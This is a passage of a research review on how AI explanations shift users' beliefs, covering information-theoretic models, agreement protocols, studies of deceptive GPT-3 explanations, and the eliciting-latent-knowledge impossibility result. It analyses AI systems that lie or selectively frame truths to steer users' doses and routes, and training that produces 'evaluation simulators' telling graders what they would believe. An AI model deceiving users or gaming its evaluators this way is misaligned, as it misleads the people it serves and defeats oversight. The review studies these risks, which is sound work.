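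The user with flat beliefs learned nothing from "The expected dose is 2 units", but the same statement can bring another user's beliefs all the way to the system's. Suppose a user is nearly convinced that they need the low dose and starts with probabilities of about 0.844, 0.062 and 0.094. The system's probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 are 0.53, 1.6 and 4.8 times as large. These ratios triple at each step, so their logarithms lie on a straight line, and the statement moves this user to the system's probabilities. Conversely, the statement about a 10% chance fails for a user who starts at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. This user keeps their preference for the low dose and arrives at 0.675, 0.10 and 0.225, which reduces the distance only from 0.166 nits to 0.129.

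Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on the receiver as much as on the content. Enßlin and colleagues show that a sender who knows the receiver's prior needs only one topic, ln(p/q) (they give it the opposite sign), whose expected value is D(p, q). But to state that topic, the sender has to give the ratio of her belief to the receiver's for every state, which the receiver can multiply by his own beliefs to get hers. This generally takes as much information as stating her beliefs directly. Using one topic shortens the message when the ratio has a short description in words, such as "you're right about everything except the middle dose".

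A sender who doesn't know the user's prior can list her own probability for every state. That takes two numbers for three doses, since the third follows from the others, but over a million for a patient with 20 yes-or-no symptoms. This is a good reason for a system to ask what the user already thinks before explaining anything.

### Choosing what to leave out

A user may not need to know the system's full beliefs to choose an action. Suppose the harm from a wrong dose grows with the square of the error. The expected harm under the system's probabilities is then 0.9 for a dose of 2 units and 1.9 for either of the other doses, so 2 units is the best choice even though it is probably not the exact dose needed. For this decision, the user needs to know only that the expected dose is 2 units. But if a dose helps only when it is exactly right, 2 units is the worst choice, and a user who relies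 on the same true statement may choose it.

Enßlin and colleagues generalise the first case. If a sender knows exactly how the receiver's outcome depends on his action and the situation, one well-chosen topic is enough to make him act as she would in his place. If she knows less about his aims, she has to tell him more. For example, if she knows only that the harm grows with the fourth power of the error, she can send the expected values of the quantity, its square and its cube.

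Often the sender knows only roughly where accuracy matters. The student with the headache gains little from learning whether it is a migraine or a tension headache if he would take the same painkiller for both, but a great deal depends on what he does if it is a bleed. Enßlin and colleagues give each situation a weight w, which measures how sharply the receiver's outcome worsens as his action departs from the best one. The weighted and rescaled probabilities are what they call attention:

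A = w × p / Σ (w × p)

Relative attention entropy is the relative entropy between the sender's attention and the receiver's:

D_w = Σ A(sender) × ln[A(sender) / A(receiver)]

This is the rescaled score that gives a sender no reason to exaggerate. So if every weight is positive, the weights matter only when the message can't convey her beliefs exactly.

In their example, a sender thinks that a quantity s is near −1 or near 1, with equal probability. Each possibility is a bell curve with variance σ². Her message can give the receiver only a single bell curve, with mean m and variance v, and the weights are exp(λs), so a larger λ makes the right-hand peak more important. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(λs) moves its centre by λ times its variance and leaves its width alone. The sender's attention therefore has a mean of tanh λ + λσ² and a variance of σ² + 1 − tanh² λ. The best single curve has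 the same mean and variance as this attention. Undoing the shift on the receiver's side gives

m = tanh λ − λ / cosh² λ

v = σ² + 1 − tanh² λ

The results below use σ² = 0.1. The last column gives the ordinary relative entropy between the sender's beliefs and the receiver's.

| λ | Weight at 1 relative to weight at −1 | Receiver's mean | Receiver's variance | Information lost (nits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
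| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.1 |

With equal weights, the receiver gets a broad curve that covers both peaks. As λ grows, the curve narrows onto the right-hand peak and eventually reproduces it exactly. The older approach, which weights the terms of relative entropy without rescaling, does much worse. It always gives a variance of σ² + 1 and a mean of tanh λ + λσ², so at λ = 4 the receiver has a broad curve centred on 1.40, well past the right-hand peak.

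As the last column shows, at λ = 4 the receiver is almost certain that s is near 1, while the sender thinks −1 is just as likely. The receiver is ready to act where his action matters but very badly informed about everything else. This tradeoff is sensible only if the weights are right and he doesn't later use the belief for another purpose. For example, a chatbot that explains a headache entirely in terms of the emergency may get the student to hospital but also leave him convinced that he is dying.

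The measure also doesn't match its motivation. If a sender only wants to help, the right score is the squared difference mentioned earlier, taken between the two sets of attention values. The logarithmic version follows if she expects the receiver to judge her by the attention his updated beliefs gave to what actually happened. For small errors, this version divides each squared difference by the sender's attention, so the same error counts less in the situations that matter most.

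### Searching for common ground

All of this assumes that the two parties already share a language. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models the search for shared knowledge that an explanation can build on. For example, an engineer explaining a random forest (a program that combines the votes of many decision trees) to a doctor might succeed by starting from second opinions, which doctors know well, and fail by starting from the mathematics. The doctor has the relevant knowledge either way, but the engineer has to find it before the conversation ends.

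In the model, the explainer has a network of N_R concepts, and the listener already has N_K of them. The concept that needs explaining is one the listener lacks. At each step the explainer brings up one concept, and the explanation succeeds as soon as the listener recognises one, because the explainer can then lead them along the links from that concept to the new one. Both parties are honest and rational, want the same thing and communicate without noise. Truong and colleagues also assume that every concept links directly to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. The expected number of steps is then

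N_R / (N_K + 1)

An explainer with 300 concepts needs 150 steps on average if the listener shares one of them, about 27 if they share 10, and 10 if they share 29.

Whether the explainer and listener get that far depends on when they give up. Neither knows how many concepts they share, and they have reason to lower their estimate after each failure. If they start by treating every possible amount of overlap as equally likely, the model puts their chance of success at 1/2 on the first attempt and, if each earlier attempt has failed, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and 1/5 on the fourth. If each attempt takes effort worth 22% of the value of success, rational parties stop after three failures, because a 1/5 chance no longer justifies the effort. If the listener in fact shares 100 of the explainer's 299 other concepts, about 29% of the time they will stop before finding any of them.

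Parties who are confident about the overlap persist for longer. A failure barely changes their estimate and rules out one wrong candidate, so the chance of success can rise at first. Truong and colleagues simulated this for 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. The expected benefit of another attempt rose and then fell when the variance of the parties' estimate was half the mean, and fell from the start when the variance was at least the mean. Truong and colleagues conclude that stopping is optimal whenever the next attempt would take more effort than its expected benefit justifies. That rule stops too early while the chance of success is still rising, since an attempt that isn't worth the effort on its own may lead to others that are.

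Truong and colleagues prove that, in their model, explanation can fail between honest and rational people who share knowledge. Estimating how often it fails between people and AI systems requires much less secure assumptions. They call their fully linked network a best case, because in a sparse one the explainer could reach only the neighbours of concepts already tried. But their explainer also searches blindly, whereas a real user can say "I'm a nurse", and a chatbot trained on vast amounts of human writing can estimate fairly well what most nurses know. In a sparse network, a concept the listener nearly recognises is also a clue about where to look next.

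The claim that experts are harder to understand assumes that the number of concepts they share with the listener stays fixed as their knowledge grows. If that number grows in proportion, the difficulty levels off. An explainer whose listener shares half of their concepts needs about two attempts, whether they have 300 concepts or 3 million. For most questions that people ask a chatbot, the user and the chatbot share thousands of everyday concepts, and the harder task is to find one that helps explain the answer. The model omits this task, because any shared concept will do and the listener accepts a chain of any length. It also treats success as all or nothing, although a listener may accept the new concept and still give it a very different probability from the explainer's.

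### Agreement through conversation

In a conversation, the user and the system can each learn from the other, and a theorem suggests that they should then agree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

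Let M be the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge. The user's information divides M into smaller groups. The user must give the event the same probability, a, in every group, because otherwise a would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M is an average over these groups, so it is also a. The same reasoning about the system's information shows that this probability is also b. If the user and the system share a prior, the event has only one probability given M, so a equals b. If their priors differ, a and b may differ too.

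Even when the theorem applies, the user and the system can agree on a probability without combining what they know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each of them sees a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of one half, and hearing the other's figure changes nothing. They agree immediately, although their combined information would answer the question. They may also agree on one event and disagree on others. For example, both may give a 10% chance that 2 units is the right dose, but put most of the remaining 90% on different doses.

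Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calls a common prior a very strong assumption for people and AI systems, and unlikely even between two people. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two parties with a common prior can agree to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states the world has. Without a common prior, Nayebi's guarantee is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient make D more than a billion. This is an upper bound, and particular conversations may be far shorter. But Nayebi also assumes that each party knows what the other can initially tell apart, which is hardly true of a patient and a chatbot.

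Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the common prior with a condition on track records. They imagine a doctor and a model that discuss a new patient each day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see how this one reacts to touch. The doctor and the model take turns estimating the probability that the patient has a disease until their estimates are within ε of each other, and later they learn whether the patient has it. Each party's estimates must be right on average, given the other's latest estimate. For example, on days when the doctor answers the model's 40% with 30%, the patient should have the disease 30% of the time.

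This is enough to limit how long the conversation lasts. When a party revises the other's figure in this calibrated way, the average squared error falls by the average squared size of the revision. If the two still differ by more than ε on a fraction δ of days, each round cuts the average error by at least δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds. With both ε and δ at 0.1, the doctor and the model need at most 1,000 rounds to agree to within 0.1 on at least 90% of days. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of numbers, the limit drops to 1/(δε), or 100 rounds.

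Longer conversations also bring a larger guaranteed gain in accuracy, so the doctor and the model get closer to the truth as they reach agreement. They may agree on a figure that neither began with, so a researcher checking whether the doctor matches the model has to use the model's final beliefs. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any model satisfy the condition, but they have to assume that the doctor satisfies it. The condition also makes sense only over many cases with known outcomes, which someone asking about a single headache doesn't have.

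### An exam for the user

Even when an explanation meets every formal condition, someone still has to check what the user took from it. In a 2017 post, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Stuart Armstrong proposed rewarding an AI system when the person can answer questions after its explanation. He worried that a system could mislead people while telling the literal truth, for instance by saying that a plan will reduce cancer without mentioning that it will do so by killing everyone. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) similarly defines understanding a subject as giving satisfactory answers to questions about it, including a high average score across all of them.

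Armstrong's exam uses two AI systems that start with the same prior, P. The designers write a huge list of yes-or-no questions that are close to 50–50 under P, and include the opposite of each question so that always answering "no" is right only half the time. The first system then receives new evidence, updates to P′ and explains to the person what it has learned. The second system, which has only P and gets no information from the person, then rewrites a randomly drawn question in plain language, and the person answers it. Both systems earn a reward if the answer is right. Since the first system can't predict the question, and the list is too long to memorise, its best strategy should be to convey a general understanding. The exam is occasional and unannounced, so that most explanations need no test.

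In the dose example, the user who heard "2 on average" and took it to mean "probably 2" would fail an exam that asked whether the patient needs 2 units. But a yes-or-no answer shows only which side of 50% a belief lies on, so the user with flat beliefs and the user who matches the system would both say "no" and pass. Asking for a probability and scoring its logarithm would distinguish them. One question also measures one person poorly, since somebody who guesses passes half the time. It still works as an incentive for the system because the rewards average out over many users. Where the system's own estimate decides which answers are right, passing shows that the user agrees with P′, which may be wrong.

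Choosing the questions is a harder problem. In the comments on *True understanding comes from passing exams*, one reader could not think of a subject where a machine could generate a vast number of formal questions that people would not understand at first but could learn to. Another suggested that the first system might have the person memorise a coded string as a series of imagined objects. The second system could then replace a question about proteins with one asking whether the third object is a warm colour, and the person would pass without understanding anything. Armstrong replied that this would be brittle, because both systems would need to know the exact sequence. But Armstrong considered it an open question whether memorised data could work better than understanding on a list of over a billion questions.

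The common prior is also a problem between the two AI systems, because the second must know everything the first does except the new evidence. Designers could use a copy of the first system saved before the evidence arrived. But if the first system has since learned other things that should count as background knowledge in the exam, they would need a version that has this later knowledge but not the evidence, and no such version ever existed.

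Most questions generated this way would also concern things nobody cares about. Armstrong (2017), in *Understanding the important facts*, contrasts the air pressure in Antarctica with whether there are still free humans. He proposes that someone understands the important facts about a possible world if no short statement that makes their beliefs more accurate would radically change how good they think that world is. True statements can alarm people needlessly, so he adds that a change doesn't count if further accurate statements would undo it. This addition is risky because a sufficiently persuasive system might find a true and reassuring reply to almost any alarm, including a justified one.

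## Does the system tell users what it believes?

A user can come to share the system's beliefs only if the system reports them, and its developers may have had other aims, such as selling something or keeping users happy. In the entropic model, a message names a topic and gives an expected value for it. Enßlin and colleagues call the sender honest if that value is her own expectation and lying if it is not. The expectation doesn't have to be correct, so in the dose example the system is honest when it reports its expected dose of 2 units, even if the patient needs 3. The sender is also free to choose the topic, so she can steer the receiver either by lying or by choosing which of her beliefs to report.

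### Steering with a lie

After a message, the receiver updates his beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A slight change to that action would neither help nor harm him on average, so the expected slope of his utility there is zero. A liar can exploit this by reporting that the expected slope is zero at the action she wants him to take. If he trusts her and makes a maximum-entropy update, he adopts that value, and her preferred action then has the highest expected utility under his new beliefs.

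Suppose a seller of medicine has built the system to get people to take 2.6 units. The user can measure out any amount, and the harm from a wrong dose grows with the square of the error. If s is the dose needed and a is the dose taken, the user's utility is −(a − s)², and its slope with respect to a is 2(s − a). The user does best in expectation by choosing the dose at which the expected slope is zero, which is the expected value of s. The system therefore says "the expected dose is 2.6 units", although its own expectation is 2.

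A user who starts with equal probabilities for doses of 1, 2 and 3 units moves to about 0.08, 0.24 and 0.68. The user who started out nearly convinced of the low dose moves to about 0.16, 0.08 and 0.76. Their beliefs still differ, but both take 2.6 units. The seller needs to know what the users want, but not what they believed beforehand, because the update moves any prior to the expectation she reports, as long as the prior gives some probability to doses both below and above it. If only the exact dose helps, the same lie leads both users to take 3 units instead of the 2.6 she intended.

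The lie takes the first user from 0.15 nits away from the system's beliefs to 0.49. Enßlin and colleagues argue that lying is risky in the long run, since the receiver may notice that the messages predict badly and stop listening, or even act against the sender's interests. That deterrent depends on repeated dealings and visible outcomes. (How far to discount a source one already doubts is a separate problem.)

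### Steering with the truth

An honest sender with interests of her own can still choose what to talk about. In an example from Enßlin and colleagues, the unknown situation is a point on a plane. Suppose, for instance, that a user wants to walk to a restaurant but knows only vaguely where it is. The user's beliefs about its location form a wide, round bell curve centred on where they stand. The system's beliefs are narrower and centred 1 km to the east. But the system would prefer the user to end up at a different point, found by rotating the restaurant's position around the user's starting point by an angle φ. If φ is 90°, that point is 1 km north of the start.

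The system may report one number, the expected distance to the restaurant along a direction it chooses. If that direction is at an angle α north of east, an honest system reports cos α km. The user learns nothing about the perpendicular direction, so they walk cos α km in the direction the system chose. This takes them cos² α km east and cos α × sin α km north.

With α at 0°, the message is "1 km east", and the user arrives where the system believes the restaurant is. With α at 45°, the message is that the restaurant is 0.71 km away, measured along the north-east line. This is consistent with the system's belief, but the user ends up half a kilometre north of the starting point, although the system believes the restaurant is due east.

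For φ = 90°, the squared distance between the user's destination and the point the system prefers is

1 + cos² α − 2 × cos α × sin α

which is smallest when tan 2α = −2, at an α of about 58°. The user then ends up 0.28 km east and 0.45 km north. Enßlin and colleagues give 45° as the best angle and describe the outcome, half a kilometre each way, as a perfect compromise. Their calculation treats the cos² α term, the squared length of the user's walk, as a constant. With the term restored, the outcome is still a compromise, but it favours the sender.

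The same correction works for other angles. The places the user can reach form a circle whose diameter runs from the start to the restaurant, and the system picks the point on the circle nearest its own target.

| Angle between interests (φ) | Best topic direction (α) | User's position, km east and north | Distance from user's ideal (km) | Distance from system's ideal (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
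| 0° | 0° | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 10° | 0.97, 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 60° | 45° | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 58° | 0.28, 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 180° | 90° | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The honest system can bring the user almost exactly to its target when their interests differ only slightly. If their interests are opposed, it can do no better than report that the expected distance north is zero, which the user already believed. Enßlin and colleagues conclude that a more complicated topic could let the system pull the user a little closer to its target, but leave the topic's exact form to future work.

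The user still does better than with no message. At 90° their beliefs move 0.14 nits closer to the system's, whereas "1 km east" would have moved them 0.5 nits closer. This fits the earlier result that an honest message can't push a maximum-entropy reader further from the system's beliefs. The user could get the rest by asking how far east the restaurant is, since an honest system must then either answer or visibly decline. Over many walks they could also notice that the restaurants are always to the right of the line the system chose. A user who suspects this from the start should treat the system's choice of topic as evidence, as in the Monty Hall puzzle.

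### How readers respond to false explanations

In the model, lies work because the receiver trusts the sender completely. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how far real readers accept false reasons. Their 1,192 US participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each one, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the others also saw a reason. Around half of the feedback was wrong, which the participants learned only at the end.

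The reasons came from a version of GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI first released in 2020 and that is far weaker than current models. The researchers had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", checked the facts and logic, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. "Deceptive" here means contrary to the facts. For a made-up headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour. The researchers didn't measure what GPT-3 believed, so the results concern how false arguments affect readers and can't show whether the model was lying in the entropic sense.

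The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only the headlines, with 589 participants and 11,780 judgements. The coefficients of its main regression add up to these average ratings:

| Feedback | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Correct label with honest explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
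| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

Most of the damage came from the label. Compared with a correct label, a wrong one lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and raised belief in false ones by 0.7. A deceptive explanation added about a quarter of a point in each case. That was enough to reverse the order, so that people who read deceptive explanations rated false headlines as more believable than true ones. (For true headlines, Danry and colleagues quote drops of 1.72 and 0.72, but these figures are interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones.)

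For trivia, adding an explanation to a wrong label made no statistically significant difference. The trivia materials may also be unreliable. Flight recorders are bright orange, but Danry and colleagues give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and classify the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

The main claim in both versions is that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones. Deceptive explanations did change ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But this comparison was not part of the registered plan, and it counts movement in either direction. Someone who rates a true headline at 4.5 can move only half a point when an honest explanation confirms it, but can move much further when a deceptive one denies it. If most participants leaned towards the truth to begin with, deceptive explanations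 would have produced larger changes even if both kinds were equally convincing.

Whether an explanation was logically valid made some difference. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid when its claims, if true, would establish the label. By their estimates, false headlines scored about 2.58 when the deceptive explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was not, while for true headlines validity hardly mattered (2.48 against 2.46). They take this as a reason to teach people logic. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.02 and only 28 headlines. Teaching logic would also not be enough, because a valid argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise, and readers can't identify that premise by logic alone.

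Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Participants who trusted AI more gave more weight to wrong labels given without explanations, but adding explanations did not widen that difference.

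### Why rewarding good answers may not produce honest ones

If readers can't reliably spot false explanations, developers might train systems not to give them. But the most valuable answers are about things the developers can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about matters hidden from the people who ask.

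Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, model the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show causal relationships, the system's observations and decisions, and what earns it reward. They consider questions about the world, such as whether the sun was shining when a weather station took its readings, not whether a system describes its own reasoning faithfully. Unlike in the entropic model, they call an answer honest if it names the value the system considers most probable. If a system thinks the patient needs either 1 or 3 units, with equal probability, then either answer is honest by their definition and 2 is dishonest, although 2 is the system's honest expectation. A best guess also leaves out how confident the system is.

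In favourable cases, rewarding true answers is enough to encourage honest ones. If a system earns 1 point for a true answer and nothing for a false one, its expected reward for an answer equals the probability it assigns to that answer being true. It therefore does best by naming the dose it considers most probable, even if that dose turns out to be wrong. Friedl and colleagues compare the system to a football referee whom the league pays for every call that a perfect video review confirms. A referee who trusts the linesmen should follow them, and his calls are honest even when they mislead him.

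A system can still get the most reward by giving the answer it considers most probable, even if the evaluator makes random mistakes. If the evaluator reverses one verdict in ten by chance, an answer with probability P has an expected reward of 0.9P + 0.1(1 − P), or 0.1 + 0.8P, which is highest for the most probable answer. Predictable mistakes, however, reward dishonest answers. Suppose the graders always mistake a sudden headache in a young person for a migraine. A system that can tell the cause is a bleed then gets more reward for saying "migraine". Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every system that maximises its reward in training gives dishonest answers of this kind. They call such a system an evaluation simulator because it reports what the evaluator would believe.

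Their main theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training at all. An engineer, say, grades a system's judgements of whether pieces of code are correct, and gets every one right because the code is simple. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Throughout training, the engineer's verdict and the system's best guess about the code coincide. A system that reports its best guess and a system that predicts the engineer's verdict give the same answers and earn the same reward.
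2. By assumption, the training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training, so it may produce either one.
3. Somewhere outside training there is code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer. The honest system calls it incorrect. The simulator also recognises the flaw, but calls the code correct because the engineer would.

So no method of this kind is certain to produce an honest system, however good the feedback. The result is secure but depends heavily on the second step, because once training can't distinguish between two systems, it clearly can't guarantee the better one. The same argument applies to any behaviour that matters in situations the training left out, and Friedl and colleagues prove a general version without reference to honesty.

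The words "with certainty" also matter, because the theorem gives no probability and would hold even if only one training run in a billion produced a simulator. Actual training methods usually find some solutions more easily than others. Training might usually favour honesty if predicting the evaluator takes extra machinery on top of knowing the facts, but it might favour the simulator if systems learn early on, from human writing, to predict people's judgements. The theorem can't settle which it favours, though experiments might.

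The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour. Developers who could read a system's beliefs from its internal activity could reward honesty directly, although such readings can easily be wrong, as the probe that failed on negated sentences shows. The theorem also applies only if the evaluator makes mistakes in some cases outside training. Better tools for checking answers would reduce the number of such cases, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

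### Whether competing advisers can make up for it

More hopeful research examines whether users can benefit from competition between AI systems that may each have their own aims. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who talks to several AI advisers, none of which shares the user's aims. They prove that the user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser if the user's utility is close to a weighted average of the advisers' utilities.

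Suppose the advisers withhold information and the user does worse as a result. The user's utility is an average of the advisers' utilities, so full disclosure would raise that average, and at least one adviser would gain from it. If that adviser can inform the user without the others' help, it will, so the advisers can't keep withholding the information.

In the restaurant example, one honest system with interests 10° to the north of the user's leaves the user 0.17 km from the restaurant. If a second honest system has interests 10° to the south, and each can report as many numbers as it likes, either can reveal the full position and the other can't honestly contradict it. If neither system would prefer full disclosure to the outcome, the user ends up within about 0.03 km of the restaurant.

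The conditions are demanding. The advisers have to pursue their own aims strategically and reach an equilibrium, in which none of them gains by changing its approach alone. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover advisers that collude. In the basic result, each adviser commits in advance to a way of conducting the conversation, and the user responds optimally. Collina and colleagues relax this for a user who only tends to choose better options more often, and for one who tries the advisers and then keeps the best.

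All of this also depends on the advisers' interests differing in the right way. If both systems' interests favor the user being 10° to the north, no average of those interests comes close to the user's, and neither system has an incentive to correct the other. This may well happen when companies train their systems on similar data with similar graders, because systems that have learned to say what those graders would approve of will agree with one another wherever the graders are wrong.

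## How do people revise their beliefs when an AI advises or explains?

The user in the formal model trusts every message and makes the smallest change to their beliefs that fits it. Researchers who study actual people usually compare them with another ideal, Bayes' rule. A person who follows it multiplies their odds on a hypothesis by a ratio, which shows how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

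updated odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose the student with the headache puts the chance of a bleed at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the chatbot warns of a bleed four times as often when there is one as when there isn't, its warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. That ratio is hard to know, since it depends on how often the chatbot would give the warning in each case.

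### Expecting the system to see what you see

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, used Bayes' rule to model what people believe about a system's output. Their work predates ChatGPT and concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The user's task is to guess which label the AI gave, even if that label is wrong.

According to the theory, people who see no explanation expect the AI to choose the label they would choose themselves. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. People who do see an explanation compare it with the one they would have given for each label, and favour the label for which the two are most alike. The explanations in this case are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the AI. As a formula,

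P(label, given the map) = P(label) × L(label) / Σ P(label) × L(label)

L(label) = λ × exp[−λ(1 − s)]

P(label) is the projected prior, and s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the AI's map and the map people would draw for that label. The likelihood L falls exponentially as the maps become less alike, and λ sets how fast. The exponential form comes from Shepard's law in psychology, which describes how readily people generalise from one thing to a similar one.

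In one trial, people who saw only the picture tended to think that the AI had labelled it a toaster, while others who also saw the map correctly concluded that the label was "quill". Suppose the prior was 0.8 for toaster and 0.2 for quill, and λ was 5. Suppose also that the AI's map had a similarity of 0.2 to the map people would draw for a toaster and 0.7 to the one they would draw for a quill. The likelihood for quill is then about 12 times the likelihood for toaster (exp(2.5)), and the probability of quill rises from 0.2 to about 0.75.

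Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures and a standard classifier, ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose between two possible labels, one of which was always correct. A control group of 41 saw only the pictures, and the researchers used their answers as the prior. Another 46 also saw the saliency maps. Two further groups outlined the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers used the average outlines as the maps people would have given.

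In 73% of trials, the control group, which saw no maps, guessed that the AI had labeled the picture correctly. The maps raised the share of correct guesses by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and lowered that share by about 3 points when the AI was right. A map can show that the AI focused on the wrong part of a picture, but an AI sometimes focuses on strange features and still gets the label right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people guessed worse with the map than without it.

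The formula reproduced this pattern without any information about which labels were wrong, and its predictions correlated at .86 with participants' answers. That correlation somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because the prior came from other people's answers about the same pictures and would presumably correlate well by itself. Stronger evidence is that adding the likelihood improved on the prior alone (p = .006). The predictions got worse when the researchers compared the maps pixel by pixel, or used a likelihood that did not fall steadily with dissimilarity.

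The 73% figure is weaker evidence for projection, because someone who thinks that classifiers are usually right, and that they are too, would give the same answers. Laboratory experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) provide clearer evidence. People treated an AI's failure at a task humans find easy, or its success at one humans find difficult, as highly informative about its overall performance. This inference makes sense when judging a human, but an AI that fails at something easy may still be good at much else.

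The same habit affects what people use language models for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to judge where else it might succeed. People did this consistently enough for a program to predict their judgements. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, such as GPT-4 at the time, could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because they didn't succeed where people expected them to.

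### Choosing an explanation for its effect on the reader

If people interpret explanations in predictable ways, a system can choose its explanations accordingly. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a framework for this called Bayesian teaching. The teacher starts with a target, which is something the learner should conclude about the AI, and chooses an explanation x with probability

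P(x, given the target) = P_L(target, given x) × P(x) / Σ P_L(target, given x) × P(x)

P_L is the probability, under a model of the learner, that x would lead them to the target. P(x) can favour simple explanations, and the sum runs over all candidate explanations. If two equally simple explanations would lead the learner to the target with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the teacher shows the first 80% of the time, or every time if it is set to pick the best one. Yang and colleagues argue that every method of explaining AI contains a model of the learner, whether stated or not, and that an inaccurate model produces confusing explanations.

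Making the user as confident as possible is appropriate when the target is a fact about the system, such as the label it gave. If the target were the right dose, and the system gave 3 units a probability of only 0.45, the same procedure would make the user overconfident. To avoid this, the target would have to be all the probabilities the system assigns to the possible doses, which the framework allows.

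*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach with ResNet-50. Participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given to each picture, and the AI was wrong in two thirds of the trials. One group saw only the picture. Another group also saw saliency maps and four example pictures, two for each label, which the teacher had chosen to lead a simulated learner to the AI's answer.

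| Correct guesses about the AI's label | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall improvement depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the rates in the first two rows also held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the share of correct guesses from about 80% to 75%. At those rates, they would do more harm than good for any classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time. Explanations that mainly make people more suspicious are therefore useful only if the system is often wrong.

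The maps helped people predict the AI's mistakes, especially with familiar categories. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, for instance, and can see from the map that the AI gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. Well-chosen examples helped people predict the AI's correct labels. Examples in general helped most with those predictions when the categories were unfamiliar, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

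The simulated learner was itself a ResNet-50 with a different final layer. Its estimates of the helpfulness of a set of examples predicted participants' success when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. The teacher therefore could not identify which examples would help in the cases where projection misleads people. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) reports a similar test with radiologists and an AI for detecting collapsed lungs. The radiologists predicted the AI's judgement correctly in 6 of 8 trials on average, but there were too few observations to establish whether their own diagnoses affected their predictions differently when the AI was wrong.

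### Advice of unknown accuracy

Many AI systems give advice without explaining it. A bank's software may flag a payment as fraudulent without giving reasons or a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to such advice (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information). They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. A bonus rewarded accurate probabilities, and the first and second answers were equally likely to determine it. Participants received no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

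About half the participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others were told that it was right about 76% of the time overall, 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. This information made almost no difference to how people revised their beliefs. It also had little effect on their estimates of the AI's accuracy, which afterwards averaged 68% in the informed group and 67% in the uninformed group.

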